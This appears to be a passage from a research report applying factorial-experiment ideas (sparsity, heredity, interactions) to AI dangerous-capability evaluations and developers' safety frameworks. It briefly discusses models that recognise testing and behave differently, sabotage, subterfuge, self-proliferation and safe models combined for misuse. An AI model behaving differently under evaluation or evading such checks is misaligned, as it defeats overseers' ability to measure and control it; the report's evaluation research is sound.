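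The smoothness argument still applies to factors that evaluators can change gradually, such as the time a system has for a task. But it gives little reason to expect small interactions among capabilities that are either absent or present.

### Factors that experts have chosen well

Experienced engineers also choose factors that make the results simple. Suppose a rectangular solar panel's output is proportional to its area, and an experimenter tries lengths and widths of one and two metres. The outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 4 units, so length and width each have a main effect of 1.5, and their interaction is 0.5. If the experimenter varies area and shape instead, only area has an effect, and there is no interaction (own example). Li and colleagues made the general point in their survey of factorial experiments that effect sparsity reflects the experimenters' knowledge as much as the system.

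Evaluators of AI systems have less of this knowledge. "Coding" and "planning" are convenient names for bundles of skills, and they may not be the factors that describe harm most simply. Suppose that a harm occurs in 40 of 100 trials when a system can both read and write code, and never otherwise. An evaluator who treats "coding" as one factor finds a main effect of 40 and no interaction. An evaluator who treats reading and writing as separate factors finds two solo effects of zero, two main effects of 20 and an interaction of 20 (own calculations).

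A poor choice of bundles can also create an interaction when only one skill matters. Suppose that "coding" and "planning" both include the skill of breaking a task into steps, and that this skill is enough to cause the 40 harmful results. The system then scores 40 with coding alone, planning alone or both. The main effects are again 20 each, but the interaction is now −20 (own calculations).

Merging twenty capabilities into five bundles reduces the number of pairs to screen from 190 to ten (own calculation), and dangerous combinations within a bundle show up as main effects. But this works only if the system has all the necessary skills when the bundle is "on". A model that reads code well but writes it badly may get a middling score for coding and cause no harm. If the next version writes code better, the harm may appear after what looks like a modest improvement.

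*Factor analysis* might show which bundles to use. It looks for a few hidden variables that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. *ADELE technical blog* notes that such analyses of language models disagree. One study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and another found only one. The blog attributes the conflict to unmet preconditions, including the need for tests broad enough to cover most of the relevant abilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) expanded an earlier analysis from five benchmarks to 32. Some of the resulting dimensions were strongly related to a subject, such as one that combined mathematics and coding, but they no longer matched clear-cut topics as they had in earlier work.

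Even a stable answer would only partly solve the problem, because factor analysis groups skills that models tend to have together, and those skills need not combine in the same way to cause harm. For example, reading and writing code may always improve together and still both be necessary to cause harm.

### Does it take a coincidence to violate heredity?

Statisticians also defend strong heredity by arguing that violations require a coincidence. Bien and colleagues quote Peter McCullagh and John Nelder, who argued that there is usually no reason to assume "a special position for the origin". If a model contains the interaction AB but no separate term for A, then A has no effect only when B equals zero. That would be strange if B were a temperature in Celsius, because 0°C has no special significance for most processes.

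Zero may well be special for a capability, because it can mean that the capability is absent. If harm requires both A and B, then A has no effect without B, and this is no coincidence. The argument therefore fails for solo effects. It is stronger for averaged effects, where zero lies halfway between off and on and does not correspond to any real system. A's averaged effect can vanish only if its effects in different settings happen to cancel.

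#### The Hao–Zhang argument

Hao and Zhang express this idea geometrically. A model with two factors has three coefficients of interest, $\beta_A$, $\beta_B$ and $\beta_{AB}$, so each possible model is a point in three-dimensional space. Strong heredity excludes only the points where $\beta_{AB}$ is nonzero but $\beta_A$ or $\beta_B$ is zero. These points lie on two planes, which have no volume, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy strong heredity with probability one. Hao and Zhang conclude that the condition is not very restrictive.

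The geometry is correct, but models in which some effects are exactly zero also have no volume, and effect sparsity favours those models. An analyst who dismisses violations of heredity because they have no volume would therefore have to dismiss sparsity too. If some capabilities have nothing to do with a harm, their coefficients do not come from a continuous distribution, and the argument does not apply.

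It also concerns effects that are exactly zero, but a screen misses small nonzero effects. Suppose the three coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator detects only coefficients larger than two standard errors. The table shows how many of the detectable interactions would have undetectable parents (own calculations).

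| Runs | Smallest detectable coefficient | At least one parent undetectable | Both parents undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.01% |

In every row, strong heredity holds with probability one by Hao and Zhang's standard. Yet with 16 runs, a screen that relied on it would be wrong about three-quarters of the interactions. The problem also grows with the number of capabilities. If 20 capabilities all have main effects drawn in this way, a 400-run experiment has only a 12% chance of detecting all 20 (own calculation).

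The same difficulty arises in causal inference. Many methods for finding causes in data assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables look unrelated only when the causal structure makes them so. The assumption fails if, for example, one variable raises another directly but lowers it by the same amount through a third. Exact failures again take up no volume in the space of possible effect sizes. But *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) showed that near-failures can fill a surprisingly large part of that space, even with ten variables, about two connections per variable and a detection threshold of 0.01. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) shows that a low enough threshold makes near-failures as improbable as one likes. The last row of the table shows the same for heredity, but with 40,000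 runs, which few evaluators can do.

#### Heredity by a change of coding

Because heredity depends on the coding, Hao and Zhang say it is meaningless to discuss it without specifying one. A very small change of coding is sometimes enough to make a model obey it. Let $y = 10 + 20x_Ax_B$, with −1 for off and +1 for on. This has an interaction and no main effects. If the analyst adds 0.01 to both codes, so that off is −0.99 and on is 1.01, the model becomes

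$$y = 10.002 - 0.2z_A - 0.2z_B + 20z_Az_B$$

in the new variables (own calculation). Strong heredity now holds, although the system and its responses are unchanged.

*An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2020) recommends a shift of this kind to make fitted models obey heredity. The shift works for reporting a model, but it does not help a screen find A or B. In the paper's simulations, the true model obeyed strong heredity, yet the *lasso*, a standard selection method that shrinks small coefficients to zero, still missed between 46% and 73% of the parent main effects (own calculation from the paper's results). Heredity was hard to use even though it held, because the data were noisy and the parent effects were no larger than their interactions.

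Hao and Zhang suggest calling a factor important if it has an effect of its own or takes part in any interaction, a definition that does not depend on the coding. Every interaction then has important parents by definition, but a screen on main effects may still miss them. Hao and Zhang add that the first stage of a two-stage method treats interactions as noise, which makes weak main effects harder to detect. In their simulation with 1,000 candidate factors and 200 observations, a two-stage method found all the important main effects in only 62% of runs. A method that could add interactions as it went along found them all in every run.

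### Capabilities that rise together

A screening experiment needs factors the experimenter can set independently. An engineer can combine a high temperature with a low pressure, but it may be hard to find a model that is excellent at planning and very poor at coding.

To measure how closely benchmark scores move together, analysts use *principal components*, which are weighted sums of the scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In Krakauer's set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for tests of human abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, the first five components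 accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores on 32 benchmarks.

Other results leave more room for specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a larger and more varied collection, and its first component captures only about half the variation. The second component is borderline significant and separates out models, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds a single general factor, but some benchmarks remain related after the analysis accounts for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation.

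The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer divided models by release date and compared them on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. But the last group has only four models, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated (own calculation). Krakauer says a second factor cannot be confirmed with so few models.

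The high correlations may also be due in good part to differences in models' release dates. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that the figure depends on the range of release dates. Newer models do better than old ones at almost everything. If two skills are uncorrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, but the newer generation averages four within-generation standard deviations higher on both, the correlation across all the models is 0.8 (own calculation). Krakauer adds that models are not independent draws from a population, because developers train them on overlapping data and design each one to improve on the last.

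#### What correlation does to a comparison of models

Suppose an evaluator compares 40 models, of which 20 have capability A and 20 have capability B, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then 18 models have both, 18 have neither, two have only A and two have only B. If B alone raises harm by 50 points and A has no effect, models with A will appear 40 points more harmful on average than models without it. The estimate of the interaction between A and B is also imprecise, because it depends heavily on the four models with only one capability. Its variance is 2.8 times what it would be with ten models in each group (own calculations). Those four models are also likely to be unusual in other ways.

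Analysing each pair separately may not solve this. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, show that the interaction measured for a pair on its own can differ from the one in a model that contains all the factors, although the two agree in a special case where the factors are independent.

#### Ways to vary a capability

Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by changing one system instead of comparing different ones. The table shows how the main ways to do this differ from comparing existing models (own assessment).

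| Method | What it identifies | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn tools on or off | The effect of access to a tool, for a given model | It cannot remove what the model already knows |
| Fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on a skill | The effect of that extra training | The training may also change other skills and tendencies |
| Filter the training data | The effect of never having seen certain material | Each combination needs its own training run, and the filter may remove other useful material |
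| Compare existing models | Which capabilities and harms occur together | Models differ in many other ways |

Tools are the closest match to the factors in an industrial experiment. An evaluator can set each one independently, repeat every combination and keep the rest of the system the same. With tools, the 24-setting screen of 20 capabilities described earlier would require 24 configurations of one model. Varying the capabilities by filtering training data would require training 24 models from scratch, which most evaluators can't do.

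The effect of a tool depends on the model that uses it. A code interpreter may make no difference to a model that writes poor code and a large difference to its successor. A tool experiment therefore measures effects at only one level of skill, and the evaluator cannot assume that an inactive tool will remain inactive with a more skilled model.

Fine-tuning can change skills that can't be changed by switching a tool on or off, but the measured effect of "planning" may then include a side effect of the training, such as a greater tendency to follow instructions. Researchers can measure how much of the effect comes from extra training in general by training a second model for the same length of time on unrelated material, but this comparison can't separate two changes that the same training material always produces together. When an experiment combines two kinds of training, A and B, their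 order may also matter, in which case "A then B" and "B then A" are different settings.

### If general ability drives every hazard

The correlations among capabilities also support the best argument for relying on heredity. If general ability strongly affects every serious harm, it is an active factor, and each interaction that involves it has at least one active parent, as weak heredity requires. Bien and colleagues cite David Cox's 1984 observation that large main effects are more likely to come with appreciable interactions. If general ability has the largest effect, many important interactions should involve it. An evaluator might then track general ability and pay less attention to particular combinations.

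The second part of the argument is that a strong system rarely has truly weak capabilities. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.73, a system in the top tenth on one has only about a 4% chance of being in the bottom half on the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated (own calculations). Combinations that pair an outstanding skill with a very poor one would then be so rare that evaluators could mostly ignore them.

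How much weight this deserves depends on why scores rise together. Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a developer could stop working on some abilities, which would weaken the correlations that make uneven systems rare.

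The correlations between capabilities may already be weaker among recent models. They average 0.43 in Krakauer's latest group. At that level, the chance that a system in the top tenth on one capability is in the bottom half on another rises from 4% to about 21%, or about four of the other 19 capabilities in a set of 20 (own calculations). The 0.43 average comes from only four models, so this calculation illustrates the effect of a weaker correlation and does not estimate how uneven current systems are.

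The part about shared parents has a more basic problem that better data would not solve. Heredity saves work only if some capabilities are inactive. In the earlier screen, with five of 20 active, even the weak form excluded more than half of the pairs. If all 20 look active because each rises with general ability, neither form excludes any pairs (own calculations), so heredity would be true but would not help the evaluator narrow the search.

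General ability also doesn't help in choosing among the tools of a single model, because it is constant within that model, like a factor that is on in every run. If two tools cause harm together only in a capable model, the harm is a three-way interaction of general ability and both tools. Weak heredity requires a chain of active effects leading to that interaction, and general ability being active satisfies only the first step. The next step is that general ability interacts with at least one of the tools, meaning that the tool's effect depends on how capable the model is. The evaluator has to assume this separately, because the importance of general ability is no reason to believe it.

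A shared cause can even make dangerous combinations appear more suddenly. Suppose a harm needs five capabilities, and each works in half of all attempts, independently of the others. All five then work together in about 3% of attempts. If a more able model raises each success rate from 50% to 90%, all five work together in about 59% of attempts (own calculations). An evaluator tracking any one of the five success rates would see it less than double, while the rate of harm would rise about nineteenfold.

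## Do current AI safety evaluations rely on these assumptions?

Developers of the most capable AI systems use written frameworks to decide what to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under most of them, the developer names a few domains in which AI could cause severe harm, sets a capability threshold in each, and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

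These frameworks appear to rely heavily on a kind of sparsity, the assumption that a few foreseeable routes account for most of the danger. They appear to rely on something like heredity mainly for harms that cut across domains. This is an interpretation, because the frameworks are not screening experiments and their rules on thresholds do not mention sparsity or heredity.

### The frameworks in force

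| Developer | Framework | Domains with thresholds | What follows when a model crosses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Measures that Anthropic plans for itself, and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry |
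| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Measures to reduce the risk |

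OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest text whose current use is well documented. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit Californian and European law, it described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI applied the Critical cybersecurity threshold to the model Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR compared the texts in December 2025.

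Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, released in February, as a comprehensive rewrite, and four smaller updates had followed by July. The rewrite loosened the link between thresholds and responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stricter measures for the industry than the company plans for itself, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. METR listed cyber operations among the threat domains in version 2.2, but version 3.4 has no separate threshold for them.

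### Where heredity would enter

Let $s_i$ be a model's measured capability in domain $i$, and $t_i$ the threshold for that domain. In simplified form, the rule is to strengthen safeguards if $s_i \geq t_i$ for at least one $i$. A model below every threshold triggers no additional safeguards, even if its capabilities could be dangerous in combination. The rule is therefore safe only if every model below all the thresholds is acceptably safe.

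This resembles weak heredity if "active" means "above the threshold". The match is loose because heredity concerns average effects, while the rule concerns levels of capability. But both draw attention away from combinations of capabilities that each look unremarkable alone.

Suppose that a harm requires success at three tasks, each from a different domain, and that a model triggers safeguards when its success rate in any of these domains reaches 50%. A model that succeeds at each task 45% of the time triggers no safeguards, but if the successes are independent, it completes all three tasks in about 9% of attempts. A second model, which succeeds 55% of the time in one domain and 5% in the other two, triggers safeguards but completes all three tasks in only 0.14% of attempts, making it about 66 times less dangerous for this harm (own calculations).

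A developer could allow for combinations by lowering every threshold, by an amount that depends on how the domains combine. In the earlier example, effects add up in log-odds and the probability of harm starts at 0.25%. For a developer who will tolerate a probability of 5%, the table compares thresholds chosen for each domain alone with thresholds that keep the total probability of harm at 5% (own calculations).

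| Domains that contribute to the same harm | Total probability if each alone would bring it to just under 5% | Probability that each may reach alone if the total is to stay at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.68% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 0.45% |

With five domains, the permitted rise is again too small for most evaluations to detect. This is a severe case because it assumes every domain contributes to the same harm. If cyber skills and biological knowledge mostly lead to different harms, separate thresholds are much less of a disadvantage.

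Evaluators can also select capabilities before any threshold exists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A capability such as planning may be necessary for several severe harms, but OpenAI could still exclude it as not severe enough if its analysts consider what it does alone rather than what it adds to other capabilities.

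Even when one capability in a combination crosses a threshold, the safeguards it triggers may address only that capability. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's safeguards differ by category, and that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a model crosses the biological threshold and also has a moderate ability to act independently, it triggers safeguards against misuse by people but not against its own conduct.

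### An early warning about combinations

Researchers recognized this difficulty when they first proposed such evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) states that "the most risky scenarios will involve multiple dangerous capabilities combined together" and calls for research on which combinations would be most dangerous. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were among its co-authors, and the first developer's framework appeared that September.

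Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (its ability to spread copies of itself). These form 502 combinations of two or more, including 36 pairs (own calculations), which they did not rank. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming the model is misused or misaligned. A profile covers all the capabilities together, so this heuristic does not depend on heredity, but it also gives no procedure for deciding which profiles are sufficient.

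They deliberately left out many generally useful capabilities, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although they acknowledged that these could be relevant. This is a sensible way to keep a list short, but it leaves out many combinations. Adding just those two capabilities to the nine raises the number of combinations from 502 to 2,036, and three-quarters of these include at least one of the two (own calculations). If evaluators leave an unlisted capability switched off, the combinations that include it go untested.

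In the later frameworks, developers mostly organised their thresholds around harms. The threats METR found most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. None of the twelve policies it compared has a separate domain for long-horizon planning, political strategy or situational awareness, although domains such as misalignment or advanced autonomy may cover parts of them. These capabilities would mostly contribute to harm through other capabilities, so a separate threshold for planning might be hard to define. Without one, a large improvement in planning counts only if it raises a result in one of the named domains.

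### Thresholds that already test combinations

That last point can also support the frameworks. In experimental design terms, a domain such as cybersecurity is closer to a response than to a factor. When evaluators give a general-purpose model a long task, they do not switch off its ability to read, plan or write code. If the task needs all three, the model can succeed only by combining them, so the evaluator observes the joint result without having to assume which of the three has a main effect.

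Many thresholds describe a whole task or outcome. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a system could help someone do or could do by itself. One of its Critical biological thresholds describes a model that, when connected to tools and equipment, completes an entire process without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could complete the whole process with the model instead of recruiting a rare specialist. Meta begins with scenarios that could lead to a catastrophe and asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry them out.

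A whole-task test can still miss a combination if the evaluators use a weaker version of the system than people will use. METR found that seven of the twelve policies express an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluations. If that means giving the model every tool users will have, the test resembles a run with all the factors on. Such a run should reveal whether a monotone hazard exists, provided the evaluators are looking for that particular harm.

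Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to explicitly defining a combination. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge. The danger arises when these conditions occur together, and two of them, reliance and access, depend on how people deploy the model. Anthropic's framework therefore does consider a combination of moderate capabilities for this hazard. NVIDIA's risk categories also go beyond single capabilities, since they depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy.

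#### Minimal sets of capabilities

Google DeepMind's definition goes further in principle and describes a conjunctive hazard. The company identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and defines each threshold as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model would need to follow one.

An evaluator with a complete list of the minimal dangerous sets of capabilities would not need to assume heredity. Any monotone hazard with two outcomes, harm or no harm, can be described by its minimal sets, because the harm occurs exactly when a system has every member of at least one of them. For example, if A and B together are dangerous, and so are B, C and D, the minimal sets are {A, B} and {B, C, D}. The evaluator would only have to check each set, whether or not any member has a visible effect alone.

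A full list could be very long, since a single hazard can have up to 184,756 minimal sets with 20 capabilities (own calculation). Google DeepMind considers only the main paths that its analysts foresee. This is reasonable if dangerous sets are few and experts can recognise them, which amounts to assuming sparsity among the paths. The planners of the Japanese welding experiment relied on the same kind of foresight, and Box and Meyer's objection to them has some force here. However, AI risk analysts can reason backwards from a harm to what it requires, whereas the welding engineers had to guess how settings would affect a weld.

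Current evaluations rely on the heredity assumption for combinations of capabilities that cross domains and that nobody has written down as a path to harm. They don't rely on it for every combination, because developers also test some capabilities together. A cyber task may reveal how coding and planning combine, but it won't reveal a harm that also requires skilled manipulation of people unless the task includes people to manipulate.

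Harm from a combination of capabilities could come up in the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy requires, which must assess overall risk as well as each threat. The policy does not specify how to combine the separate assessments into the overall one, or require tests of combinations that cross domains. It does cover one link between domains, which is that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

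#### Outcomes that show up late

One weakness of thresholds for whole outcomes is that the evidence may arrive after the combination has begun to work. For example, a developer meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

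The second condition covers every capability that contributes to research, without requiring a list of them. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. If ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by nine in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by about 81. The comparison must use both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant AI contributions to the research.

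Such a quantity is hard to measure in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's unredacted figures. He also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

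According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in a filing to investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It also acknowledged that it had previously recognised an acceleration only afterwards. The policy permits decisions based on expectations, which helps with this delay but makes the decision depend on a forecast of how capabilities will combine. Past outcomes are a poor basis for that forecast when a harm needs five capabilities that each work half the time, as in the earlier example, because the outcome remains rare until all five improve.

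### Inability arguments

Developers use evaluation results to argue that a model poses an acceptable risk. A structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, is called a *safety case*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) distinguishes three usual bases for a safety case: the model lacks the dangerous capabilities (an *inability argument*), safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those capabilities (a *control argument*), or the model is unlikely to attempt the harm (an *alignment argument*).

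Combinations matter most in inability arguments. Anthropic allows an early safety case about sabotage by AI to rely heavily on the model's capability limitations. If such a case claims separately that the model can't do A, can't do B and so on, what follows about A and B together depends on how they contribute to the harm.

The easiest case is a harm that requires every capability in a set. One correct inability claim is then enough, since the probability of success at everything cannot exceed the smallest of the separate probabilities:

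$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and} \dots A_k) \leq \min_i P(A_i)$$

If a model succeeds at one necessary step of a harmful task in at most 10% of attempts, it completes the whole task in at most 10% of attempts, no matter how strongly successes at different steps are correlated. But the 10% must hold for the fully equipped system. If the model succeeds at the step in 10% of attempts without a tool and 40% with it, the 10% figure does not limit the risk from a system that has the tool.

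A model's lack of a necessary capability prevents harm only if no person or other system can supply that capability. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes do so. For example, a model's inability to plan offers little protection if its user can do the planning.

To rule out a harm that can occur in several ways, an evaluator must show that the model lacks at least one capability required by each route. Suppose the harm has three routes, which require A and C, B and D, and C and D. A and B are on the list of dangerous capabilities, while C and D look ordinary. Showing that the model lacks A and B rules out the first two routes but not the third, while showing that it lacks C and D rules out all three (own example). Whether two true inability claims together rule out the harm therefore depends on which capabilities they cover.

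Anthropic's argument on misalignment in its August 2026 *Risk Report* rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. The argument needs the second claim because testing known pathways, however thoroughly, cannot rule out an unknown one. The report also assesses specific pathways separately.

Confidence in the claims matters too. Suppose that an evaluator makes five inability claims, each with a 95% chance of being correct (own calculations).

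| How the harm uses the five capabilities | What must be correct | Confidence if errors are independent | Confidence if all the claims are right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs all five | At least one claim | Over 99.9999% | 95% |
| Any one is enough | All five claims | 77% | 95% |
| Small amounts of each add up | Five correct claims may not be enough | Not determined | Not determined |

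Errors in AI evaluations have common causes, so separate claims may be weaker evidence than they appear in the first row, where all five would have to be wrong at once. Evaluators may use weak methods for drawing out capabilities in every domain, or a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently throughout. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes. If the claims share an error like this, four more claims may add no confidence to the first.

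The last row is another case of the mixture problem. "The model can't do A" usually means that the model scored below some threshold, and the effects of several capabilities that each score below their thresholds can add up. An inability argument for this kind of harm needs either an estimate of the total effect or a direct test of the capabilities together.

Inability claims are also becoming harder to defend. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to be confident that a model had not crossed an earlier version of its AI-research threshold, and that reaching this conclusion took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already decided not to rely on those judgements alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage alongside its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

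### Risks that nobody has named

If a framework does not list a combination, the developer can find it only by looking for risks outside the list. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined whether developers commit to looking for such risks. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

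Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on predefined categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and did not define a process for detecting new threats. This supports the view that the frameworks assume sparsity, since a developer without such a process is relying on the listed categories to account for most of the danger.

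A second weakness is that every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it is willing to accept. Without a tolerance expressed as a probability and a severity, a developer can't check whether risks in different domains that are acceptable separately are still acceptable together.

The assessment has limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored written commitments, but a company may search for unknown risks without having promised to. The scores also involve judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which now requires Risk Reports explaining how the company decides which threats to assess. This makes those decisions easier to criticise, but does not by itself oblige anyone to look for unexpected combinations.

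Regulators currently leave this choice largely to developers. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the Code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers "for each identified systemic risk". The tiers must refer to model capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. A company could define a tier for a combination of capabilities, but the quoted passage does not require one, and it applies only to risks the company has already identified.

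California's Senate Bill 53 has a similar gap. It requires large developers to describe their thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The plural "capabilities" would cover those that are dangerous only in combination, but the clause lets developers set the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that the law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. A company would not violate its framework by leaving out tests of combinations that the framework never promised.

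## What have experiments on AI systems shown about combinations?

Few rules oblige developers to test combinations of capabilities, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran for other reasons. They usually varied the ingredients of training, the wording of a prompt or the *scaffold*, which is the software around a model that decides what the model sees and how often it runs. They rarely varied capabilities. Five experiments from 2026 crossed the following factors:

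| Factors | Response |
|---|---|
| Five changes to a small model's design and training | How well the model predicts text |
| Output format, persona and urgency of a prompt | Share of coding problems solved |
| Model, scaffold and benchmark | Share of safe answers |
| Framing of a decision, and the actions available | How strongly a safety-relevant fact changes the model's action |
| Language of two parts of a harmful request | Share of requests refused |

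None of the five newer experiments turns two capabilities on and off and measures a harm. An older study, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), combined whole models and found that models judged safe individually enabled more misuse together. The newer experiments are mainly useful for testing the sparsity and heredity assumptions, because they show how often interactions occur in AI systems and whether the interacting factors also have main effects.

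### Five changes to a small model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested whether published improvements to language models still help when a developer combines them. Sengupta measured the effects on loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, so a negative effect is an improvement.

| Label | Change | Main effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| E | "Experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each piece of text | −0.0983 |
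| M | Muon, a different rule for adjusting the model during training | −0.0506 |
| H | A hybrid design, in which a running memory replaces six of the eight attention layers (the parts that look back over earlier text) | −0.0365 |
| S | Extra normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model | −0.0194 |
| G | A gate on the output of the attention layers | +0.0018 |

Sengupta trained models for 16 of the 32 possible combinations, those with an odd number of the five switches on, and trained each twice from different random seeds. The differences between repeated runs suggest that noise alone would rarely produce an average effect beyond ±0.0043. The effects of the first four changes are well outside this margin, but the gate's effect is inside it.

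With only half of the combinations, the design mixes each two-factor interaction with the three-factor interaction of the remaining changes. The table shows the measured effects:

| Pair | Aliased with | Effect | Outside the margin? | Active parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH | GSE | +0.0122 | Yes | Both |
| GM | SEH | +0.0116 | Yes | M only |
| SE | GMH | −0.0111 | Yes | Both |
| ME | GSH | −0.0092 | Yes | Both |
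| GE | MSH | −0.0068 | Yes | E only |
| GS | MEH | −0.0052 | Yes | S only |
| SH | GME | +0.0030 | No | Both |
| GH | MSE | +0.0012 | No | H only |
| MS | GEH | −0.0004 | No | Both |
| EH | GMS | +0.0003 | No | Both |

The MH effect means that Muon lowers the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid design but by only about 0.038 with it. Effect hierarchy holds because the median main effect is about six times the median interaction (own calculations).

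Strong heredity fails three times, for GM, GE and GS, because the gate has no detectable main effect. Weak heredity was bound to hold, because four of the five changes are active and every pair therefore contains at least one of them. The pairs also show no tendency towards heredity, since three of the six with two active parents interact, as do three of the four that include the gate (own reading of the published effects). In the factorial experiments that Li and colleagues surveyed, 33% of pairs with two active parents interacted, compared with 4.5% of pairs with one. Ten pairs are far too few to show that the tendency is reversed in language models.

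Because of aliasing, the +0.0116 may belong to the three-factor interaction SEH rather than to GM. Strong heredity would then require SE, SH and EH all to be active, but SH and EH are both inside the margin. The same problem arises if GE is really MSH, or if GS is really MEH. So strong heredity fails whichever of the aliased effects is real, unless one of the parents that appear inactive is real and another effect happens to cancel it (own derivation).

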